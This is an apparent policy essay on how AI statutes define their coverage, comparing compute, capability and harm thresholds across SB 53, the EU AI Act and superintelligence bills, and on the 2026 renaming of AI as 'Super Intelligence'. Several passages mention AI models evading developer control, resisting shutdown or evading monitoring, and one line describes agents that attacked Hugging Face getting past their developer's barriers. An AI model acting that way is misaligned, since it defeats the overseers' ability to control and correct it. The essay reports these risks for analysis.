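Political pressure may discourage candour more than the duty to be accurate does. Anthropic's filing lists its own statements on AI safety and regulation as a business risk. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on one by Politico, describes the consequences Anthropic fears, including investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government contracts and visa decisions that affect its staff. The company could face any of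 these even if everything it said was true. Losing federal customers could cost it far more than SB 53's $1 million fine.

A duty to be accurate makes developers more reliable about what they have to disclose, but does little to make them candid about anything else. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they would respond to a critical incident, which is part of a candid assessment, but not the rest, such as their own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Legislators who want that information have to require it explicitly. The good-faith exception would suit such a requirement well, because a developer could publish an honest estimate of, say, 15% without being punished if it turned out to be wrong.

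## How the words in a law decide what it covers

A law with penalties needs terms that a company, a regulator and a court can all apply to a particular model. Most AI statutes therefore avoid "AGI" and "superintelligence" and refer instead to the computing power a developer used, its revenue, or the number of deaths its model could cause.

### Why statutes avoid "AGI"

Fletcher and Khan suggest that the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft may have rewarded delay and vagueness. A law that applied to developers only once they reached AGI would create the same incentive, because they could avoid its requirements by saying they had not reached AGI yet.

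*California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of its main terms. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model that the law will cover them, how simple it is to determine whether the law applies, and whether outsiders can check the result.

The term "AGI" does badly on all of these. Nobody can know before training whether a model will outperform people at most economically valuable work, and outsiders could not easily check afterwards. "Superintelligence" does even worse because it is harder to test for.

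A law that began at AGI might also begin too late, since a model could help someone make a weapon well before then.

### Artificial intelligence in federal law

The broadest term is "artificial intelligence". The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) defines it, in section 9401(3) of title 15, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment, "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Under the definition, these systems perceive their surroundings, build models from what they perceive and use the models to produce options. The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so it covers both software that recommends films and GPT-6 Astra.

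This definition requires nothing of developers by itself. The chapter it belongs to is about federal research, and it set up an office, an advisory committee and a network of research institutes. A broad term does little harm there, but it would be a serious problem in a law with heavy fines. The phrase "human-defined objectives" is also a problem for anyone worried about loss of control, because a lawyer could argue that a system pursuing its own goals falls outside the definition. SB 53 avoids this by referring to "explicit or implicit objectives", without saying whose.

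President Biden's executive order of October 2023 borrowed the federal definition and added a narrower term, "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task was making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block such requests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition is still a useful example of one based on dangerous abilities.

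### Systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that listing every ability such a model must have was not feasible. They instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which they call an "imperfect proxy". A model normally counts if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video.

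The Commission allows exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if it took 10²⁴ operations to train. An unusually versatile model counts even if it falls below the threshold.

The Act's duties to reduce risks and report serious incidents apply only to models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission's *Recital 111* page defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and an unchanged model can fall below it.

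A developer whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's abilities do not create one, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

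### Frontier models in California

SB 53 sets a higher compute threshold. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The model's maker is a "frontier developer", which must publish basic information about new models and report certain incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments.

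The third term, "catastrophic risk", determines what those assessments are about. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
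- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could easily find elsewhere. It also doesn't cover mass unemployment, however severe, because unemployment is not one of the three kinds of incident in the definition.

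### One model under every definition

Suppose a company called Northway trains a model called Heron, which has 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. That gives 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning brings the total to 4 × 10²⁵.

Northway had revenue of $300 million last year, and 2,000 European businesses use Heron. The model does about a third of office jobs well. In tests without safeguards, it can also guide a beginner through making a nerve agent.

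| Term | Main test | Does it cover Heron? |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence, 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes, but this creates no duties |
| General-purpose AI model, EU | More than 10²³ operations, and generates language | Yes |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk, EU | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes, with four times the compute needed |
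| Dual-use foundation model, 2023 order | Very good at seriously dangerous tasks | Yes, but the order is no longer in force |
| Frontier model, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | No, it would need 2.5 times as much compute |
| Large frontier developer, SB 53 | A frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | No, Northway fails both parts |
| Catastrophic risk, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because Heron isn't a frontier model |

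Heron's most worrying ability, its knowledge of chemistry, doesn't change how California law treats it, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models and Heron isn't one. EU law does cover Heron, but through a presumption based on compute, which would also apply to a model with as much compute and no knowledge of chemistry.

The next table compares three versions of Heron to show that a model can meet one of the three kinds of bar but not another. In the second row, Northway removes the chemistry from Heron's training data and trains the model with three times as much compute. In the third, it keeps the original model in a secure laboratory and lets only a few vetted chemists use it. The last column applies California's harm figures to all three versions, whether or not they are frontier models.

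| Version of Heron | Compute bar (10²⁶ operations) | Capability bar (2023 order) | Harm bar (SB 53's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, on public sale | Below | Above | Probably above |
| No chemistry, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations | Above | Below, if it has no other dangerous skill | Probably below |
| Original, in a secure laboratory | Below | Above | Probably below |

The harm bar is the closest to what people care about, but the hardest to apply. It depends on what a model can do, who uses it and how well its safeguards work. SB 53 gives exact figures for deaths and damage, but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be to count as a material risk. If Northway estimated a 3% chance each year of someone using Heron to kill 200 people, most people would call that a material risk, but they might disagree if the estimate were 0.01%.

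The words "single incident" could also affect whether damage meets the law's threshold. If an AI agent attacked 20 hospitals and did $60 million of damage to each, the $1.2 billion total would exceed the threshold only if a court treated the attacks as one incident.

The revenue bar has little to do with danger. If Northway trained a frontier model and the company's revenue then rose from $300 million to $600 million, it would become a large frontier developer the next year, even if the model hadn't changed. The bar spares small companies paperwork, which is reasonable for most of them. But a company with rich investors and no product, like Safe Superintelligence in early 2025, could also train a model with far more than 10²⁶ operations without having to publish a safety framework, unless it or an affiliate had enough revenue.

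Compute is a much easier test to apply than capability or harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the recitals of the EU Act, developers should know before they finish a model that it will exceed the compute threshold, because training takes so much planning. An inspector could also use Northway's records to check Heron's compute without understanding anything about nerve agents.

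Compute thresholds go out of date. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of ability each year, a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2027, and SB 53 would not cover it. The leading companies also keep using more compute, so a low threshold covers more and more models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would reduce the number of models covered, but the presumption would no longer apply to Heron.

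The EU has the better design, because it uses compute as a first guess and lets the Commission correct mistakes in both directions. The Commission can also change the threshold itself. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but the California Legislature replaced that power with annual recommendations. Changing the 10²⁶ figure will take another law. That makes the rules more predictable for companies, but it would leave a model like Heron uncovered at least until the new law passed.

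### Proposals that name superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. It describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

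That is clear enough for a petition, but a statute would have to specify what developers may not do at a given time. Suppose a company begins training a model with 100 times the compute of any earlier one. The company expects the model to be an excellent programmer, but its critics expect a superintelligence. A court can't settle the disagreement by testing the model, because it doesn't exist yet. If the authorities wait until training ends and the critics were right, the forbidden system will already be running and may be able to resist being shut down.

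Legislators can ban something before anyone is known to have done it, as several countries did with human reproductive cloning. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) cites limits on the bioengineering of humans and on nuclear technologies as precedents for restricting AI. But cloning a person requires a recognisable procedure, whereas a developer may train a superintelligence in much the same way as an ordinary chatbot, only with more computing power or better methods.

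A ban on trying to build superintelligence would apply most obviously to companies that announce that aim, such as Safe Superintelligence and Meta. They could respond by changing their names and mission statements, which would make them less candid without making their work any safer.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, does contain a definition. It describes artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

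- It can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad goals.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The second condition only requires a system to match people at most things, which is what "AGI" usually means. This makes the bill's definition much easier to meet than Bostrom's, and someone could argue that the best systems of 2026 are already close. These systems can work for long periods, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their developer's barriers, though not by changing themselves. In court, both sides would have plenty of room to argue over words such as "potentially" and "plausibly".

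However, the bill's main duties apply to developers of "advanced" AI systems, which it defines by the familiar figure of 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to submit their systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them, or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would look for and plan against dangers including superintelligence. Because the developers' duties don't depend on anyone identifying a superintelligence, the bill could be enforced before one exists.

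Aguirre starts from a more radical position but reaches a similar result. He defines full AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people, and wants governments to prevent both it and superintelligence. He proposes hard caps on the compute for training and running models, which he thinks governments could enforce through the few companies that make specialised AI chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would also face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful.

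A cap can be enforced in advance, but it is a crude way to ban superintelligence because it would block harmless large models and allow dangerous small, efficient ones. Liability is even less useful against the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, because there would be no survivors to claim damages.

The definition of superintelligence can still be useful if a law also names earlier warning signs. A legislature could set a compute limit above which developers need permission, and require them to stop and call in outside testers if a model begins to do most of their AI research or evades their monitoring. Testers can look for those abilities in existing models. The developers' duties would then depend on things that inspectors can measure, and the word "superintelligence" would explain the law's purpose, which could help a court interpret a doubtful case. Such a law would still fail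 if a model went from showing no warning signs to being a superintelligence in a single training run.

### Race, ordinary technology or hazard

The choice of definition depends partly on what legislators think they are dealing with. If they see AI as a race with China, they will want to fund research and protect the American lead, and a broad term such as "artificial intelligence" is good enough for that. If they see it as an ordinary technology, they will write rules for particular uses. Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended this approach to the Senate in 2023, calling it "precision regulation". Under such rules, a hospital that used Heron to diagnose patients would have duties, but Northway would have none for training it. Compute thresholds make sense mainly to people who see the most powerful models as dangerous in themselves.

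These views often appear together. The findings at the start of SB 53 first describe California as the world leader in AI, then cover advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, the risks of biological attacks and loss of control, and the wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The law's list of catastrophic risks and its compute and revenue thresholds reflect both the fear of such harms and the wish to spare smaller companies.

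The same framing can also support opposite policies. William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators to balance their worries about national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Biden's executive order also said the United States had to lead, but used this to justify testing and oversight. Talk of a race with China doesn't have to lead to fewer rules, although Trump used it to argue for fewer when he rejected calls to slow down in September 2026.

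### Evidence from the Senate hearings

Leach studied the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024 to trace where such ideas come from. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of their testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. She was looking for shared assumptions about AI and was guided by two theories. Steven Lukes argued that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be, and Langdon Winner argued that early ideas about a technology affect how society later governs it.

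Leach found that industry witnesses and senators shared a third idea, besides the benefits and inevitability of AI. She calls it "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building AI that promotes the country's values and interests. For example, Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned against copying China's "state-driven approach", and Senator Chris Coons worried about AI that reinforces the values of the Chinese Communist Party.

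Leach quotes representative examples of witnesses and senators expressing all three ideas, but she doesn't count how often each idea came up or how often someone disputed it. She also doesn't report having a second person code the testimony, so another researcher might have sorted it differently.

The make-up of the witness list is less clear than Leach suggests. She writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts the industry's share at ten of sixteen. But her appendix lists all 21 witnesses and describes only eight simply as tech industry. The count reaches ten only if it includes people such as Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she lists under both academia and industry. Both are prominent critics of how companies are developing AI, so they are unlikely sources of the industry's message.

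Leach infers that the industry influenced the senators, but some of her examples are in the wrong order to support this. She quotes Dally's remark that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor. Booker used it at the first hearing, four months before Dally did at the third. Coons also spoke at the first hearing, and Gupta did not speak until the fifth. The senators could have picked up these ideas from other industry sources, or from newspapers, colleagues or foreign-policy debates unrelated to AI companies.

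The influence Leach suspects has some precedent in privacy policy. She cites research by Ari Waldman, which found that technology executives described privacy as a matter of users' control over their data at more than fifteen Senate hearings between 2015 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission's guidance often deferred to the industry's practices. This makes influence on AI policy more plausible, although regulators may also adopt an industry's practices because they seem reasonable. A stronger test would compare what each senator said about AI before and after hearing particular witnesses, and then look at the bills the senator supported.

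Blumenthal's record shows why that last step matters. He told the second hearing that he didn't think a pause in AI development was "going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to think a law to slow AI, or meaningfully shape it, was impossible. Two years later, Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill that would stop companies from releasing their most advanced systems before submitting them for government testing.

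## The US government's renaming of AI as "Super Intelligence"

Laws that regulate AI mostly avoid the word "superintelligence" because it is hard to tell which systems it covers. In September 2026 the Trump administration applied the term "Super Intelligence" to all AI systems, from GPT-6 Astra to software that recommends films.

### From the United Nations to the SEC

President Trump ran a poll on his social network, Truth Social, to find a new name for AI, and "Superior Intelligence" won. He instead chose "Super Intelligence", which had not been an option, according to a report in The Atlantic that the Italian site Key4biz summarises in *Trump*.

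On 22 September Trump announced the change in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. He complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and said of the new name, "It sounds much better." MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him correcting himself from "Whoever wins AI" to "whoever wins SI". He hoped the rest of the world would adopt the term too.

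A week later, on 29 September, he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he did not mention any penalty.

Most recently, on 28 November, Trump criticised the Fox News host Shannon Bream for repeatedly saying "artificial" on her programme. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, he wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory". He did not explain who would have to use "Super Intelligence".

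### What Executive Order 14434 requires

The order is short, and the full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reasons for the change, and a policy that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting" |
| 2(a) | Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents |
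| 2(b) | Agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents |
| 3(a) | For now, SI means whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the U.S. Code calls "artificial intelligence" |
| 3(b) | The president's science adviser must propose a definition for Congress to enact within 60 days |
| 4 | Agencies must stay within existing law and budgets, and nobody can sue to enforce the order |

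Section 3(a) applies the new name to everything federal law already defined as artificial intelligence, so agencies could change the name without deciding whether any particular system was "super". But the reasons in section 1 are about "today's frontier systems", which Trump says do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence. The order therefore renames even very simple software for reasons that apply only to a small number of models.

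Section 2 applies only to new documents. An agency's contract for "AI services" signed in August can stay as it is, but an October report on that contract should refer to "SI services". Statutes don't change either, because only Congress can amend them. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), concludes that the order changes very little for most companies in the near future, since it puts no duties on private parties and has no penalties.

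The phrase "will not acknowledge" is the hardest to interpret. Taken literally, it could mean that an agency should ignore a company's letter about its "AI". But an agency could hardly ignore a statute for using the same word, and the policy applies only as far as the law permits. Arnold & Porter suggests that companies choose their words carefully in proposals and filings, but keep the older term when they cite an existing law or contract. In an alert republished by Mondaq as *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Wiley advises contractors to ask agencies to confirm that a requirement has not changed under its new name.

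Agencies quickly began to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". Key4biz reports that the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security changed their websites. Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to study the technology's risks and opportunities. In November, the Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force to stop foreign actors and fraudsters from misusing American AI.

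### The missing definition

The 60-day period for proposing a new definition ended on 28 November, the day Trump posted about the SEC. As of early December, no draft seems to be public. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, may still have met the deadline, because the order required him to send his proposal to the president but did not require anyone to publish it.

Trump asked for a definition that reflects the capabilities he described in section 1. Kratsios also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of artificial intelligence, and suggest changes to other statutes that use the term.

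If Congress changed only the name, every law would cover the same systems as before, but a narrower definition could have much larger effects. Suppose a law requires agencies to list every AI system they use to decide who gets benefits, and one agency scores applications with a simple program that counts as artificial intelligence today. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in that law with "Super Intelligence", and defined the new term as systems with the abilities of the best models, the agency could leave the program off its list, and the people whose applications it scores would lose a protection.

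Wiley expects that a new definition might instead expand the existing one to cover frontier technologies, although the existing one already seems to cover all frontier models. The firm adds that Kratsios's proposal could include an attempt to override state AI laws, which the order does not mention.

Congress is unlikely to adopt any such definition soon. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections (Novak, *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*), and they have little reason to write Trump's preferred term into law.

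### Whether the SEC can make the term mandatory

Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained what Trump meant by "mandatory". The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several things the SEC could try with companies that sell shares to the public:

- It could issue staff guidance that recommends the term, then question companies whose filings don't use it.
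- It could use its power to define terms, and tell companies that a similar term such as "artificial intelligence" might mislead investors.
- It could write a binding rule, which would probably require a formal process and an analysis of what the change would cost companies.

Guidance would be the easiest option. It would not be binding, but a company waiting for the SEC to review its prospectus might comply rather than argue about the term. The second option would be awkward to defend, because Congress uses "artificial intelligence" in federal law, and the SEC would have to explain why the same words mislead investors.

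A binding rule would have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. In *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, the free-speech group FIRE says the SEC can generally tell its employees which words to use in official communications, though not in their own time. FIRE argues that making the companies the SEC regulates repeat the president's "value judgment about a technology" would be much harder to justify.

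Key4biz mentions a 2015 appeals court ruling that limited the SEC's power to impose particular language on companies, presumably *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*. That case concerned a rule on minerals that finance war in central Africa. The rule made some companies state publicly that their products had not been found "conflict free", and the court held that this violated the First Amendment. "Super" is more flattering, but it is also a judgement that a company may not share. William Birdthistle, who used to run the SEC's investment management division, told The Atlantic that he saw no legally credible way to make the term mandatory.

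A mandate would also conflict with the SEC's own work against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. A clothes shop that used basic software to predict sock sales would have to tell investors that it relied on Super Intelligence.

So far, the SEC has only used the term in its own speeches and statements. In November, Chairman Atkins spoke at a roundtable on data "in the age of super intelligence" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data*, 2026). On 3 December, the SEC published its chief accountant's statement, "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting: The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Nothing in the title suggests a new duty for companies. Steven Levine, a nominee for the commission,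 said "AI" at his Senate hearing and then corrected himself to "SI agent".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called. The order doesn't mention the Accord, and the two do very different things. The order changes what agencies call the technology, while the Accord is about how companies control it. Arnold & Porter describes four layers of control that the companies committed themselves to:

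1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they do what people intend, during training and after release. These cover dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same things.
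4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

These commitments go further than California's SB 53 by including outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks SB 53, while nobody can sue a company just for breaking the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding". In November, Arnold & Porter wrote that the companies still had to develop the audit standards, which will determine how hard the audits are to pass. None of the four layers limits how fast companies improve their models, a limit Dario Amodei had asked for that month.

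The Accord could still have legal effects. If a company falsely tells the public that it has an independent auditor, regulators or customers could accuse it of deceptive practices, and the SEC could act if the statement mattered to investors. Courts might also come to expect the four layers of any reasonable developer, including companies that did not sign. The Accord suggests that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

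Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they’ve done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that outside auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to check the results.

The new name may have made the Accord easier to sign. In *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, Mowshowitz calls the Accord real progress and thinks the deal worked because one side cared mostly about "vibes" and the other about the substance. On this account, Trump could present the agreement as a celebration of American technology, while the companies got his signature on a document about audits.

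The Accord has "Super Intelligence" in its title, but its four layers apply to every company "training and deploying frontier models". The government's definition of Super Intelligence would have been too broad for this purpose, because it would also have required the shop with the sock software to set up a special board committee.

### Who uses the new name

Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of Nvidia were the most enthusiastic adopters. At the White House event, Huang said "AI" once by mistake and promised, "I am going to get good at this." Lawler (2026) reports in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* that Huang also calls data centres "superintelligence factories". Musk caught himself and switched to "SI" at the same event, and on 4 October he said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, but he used both terms on Tesla's earnings call later that month.

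Other companies were less committed. Representatives told Lawler privately that they would say "SI" when dealing with Trump or the federal government, and some did not expect the term to catch on anywhere else. One source compared it to "Gulf of America", Trump's name for the Gulf of Mexico, which many oil executives had adopted.

Reports disagree on whether Microsoft replaced "AI" with "SI" in its October earnings release. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) cites a 22 October Yahoo Finance post saying that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had "ditched AI for SI" in that week's earnings releases. But the Korean journalist 문 (2026), in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크*, reports that Microsoft kept "AI" in its quarterly results and used "SI" eight times in its letter to shareholders. Xataka's *Con 190.000 millones de dólares en gasto en IA* (2026) also reports that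 "SI" appears throughout the letter.

The Korean account is more likely to be right, because it distinguishes between the two documents. Microsoft's quarterly results also seem to have come out about a week after the Yahoo post, so Yahoo was probably describing the letter. *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (Quasim, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the term in early November.

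Meta's use of "SI" is weak evidence of Trump's influence, since Mark Zuckerberg was already promising "personal superintelligence" in 2025. On Meta's October call, he repeated that promise using the new abbreviation, saying that the company's goal was to bring personalised SI to everyone. SpaceX's use of "SI" in its third-quarter report was a clearer change. Amazon and Alphabet kept "AI" in their earnings announcements, although Alphabet's subsidiary Google had signed the Accord.

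California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued his own executive order requiring state agencies to call the technology only "artificial intelligence" or "AI", according to The Indian Express. "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House", he said. Developers may now have to use different terms for the same model when dealing with California and federal officials.

China has not fully adopted the term either. After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

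Americans also preferred the old name. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, from the week of the order, 53% considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The gap may shrink, because most people had only just heard of the change and familiar words have an advantage. The poll asked only which name was better, so it doesn't measure whether the new name changes how people feel about the technology, which was reportedly the purpose of the change.

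### The reasons for the change

Trump's stated reason for the change is accuracy. In the order, he argues that American inventors have gone far beyond what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use seventy years ago, and that the new term captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". He objects to the word "artificial" for much the same reason Sam Altman did in 2015.

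Journalists generally give a different reason, which is that AI is unpopular. Many Americans blame it for higher electricity prices and fear for their jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by the Hindustan Times, 71% wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley worry that the backlash will hold AI back, and describes the new label as part of an effort to change the story about AI.

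Both reasons could be genuine, but unpopularity explains more of what Trump did. He replaced "artificial intelligence" everywhere and told the United Nations that the new name sounded better. If he had cared mainly about accuracy, he could have kept the old name for ordinary software and used the new one only for the most powerful models.

The change may not help much even as marketing. Calling a data centre a "superintelligence factory" won't lower the electricity bills that lead some people to oppose it. Anyone who looks up "superintelligence" will find Nick Bostrom's book and many warnings about human extinction, so the name could make some people more afraid.

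### A danger and a spreadsheet

The most serious objection is that the term was already in use. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" in Bostrom's sense, and as far as anyone knows, no such system exists. The government now uses nearly the same word for all AI, including a spreadsheet tool that predicts next month's sales. Its version is capitalized and written as two words, but the two terms sound identical in a speech, and many reporters write Trump's version as one word. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* makes the simpler complaint that calling AI super doesn't make it so.

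Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, an opinion article, argues that the new name "normalizes the danger". It warns that if officials and companies constantly describe Super Intelligence as something America is building and leading in, people may stop asking whether anyone should build the dangerous kind. The article also claims that the name will speed up the race with China. There is no evidence yet for either effect, and Trump was already using the race to argue against regulation when he still called the technology AI. The first worry is more plausible, because anyone warning Congress about superintelligence must now first explain that they don't mean ordinary AI, such as payroll software.

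The new name can cause problems when officials restate existing policy. In an earlier executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". Agencies don't have to alter that order, but an official who restates the policy in a new memo should write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The memo would then use "Super Intelligence" even for a cheap chatbot that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

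| Meaning of "Super Intelligence" in the memo | Is the hospital case a priority? |
|---|---|
| The current definition in Executive Order 14434 | Yes, as before |
| A future definition limited to frontier systems | Only if the chatbot is powerful enough |
| Superintelligence as Bostrom defined it | No, and neither is any other case, because no such system is known to exist |

Breaking into the hospital is a crime in all three rows, so misreading the memo would affect only how much attention prosecutors give the case. A prosecutor would probably work out what the memo meant.

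On 23 September, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk. Trump did not sign the order defining the term until six days later, so diplomats did not yet have that definition to go by. Under the order's definition, Kratsios was rejecting international control of AI in general, which was already a familiar American position. Under Bostrom's definition, he was rejecting international control of a machine that could outthink everyone on Earth, the system that OpenAI had wanted an international authority to inspect in 2023.
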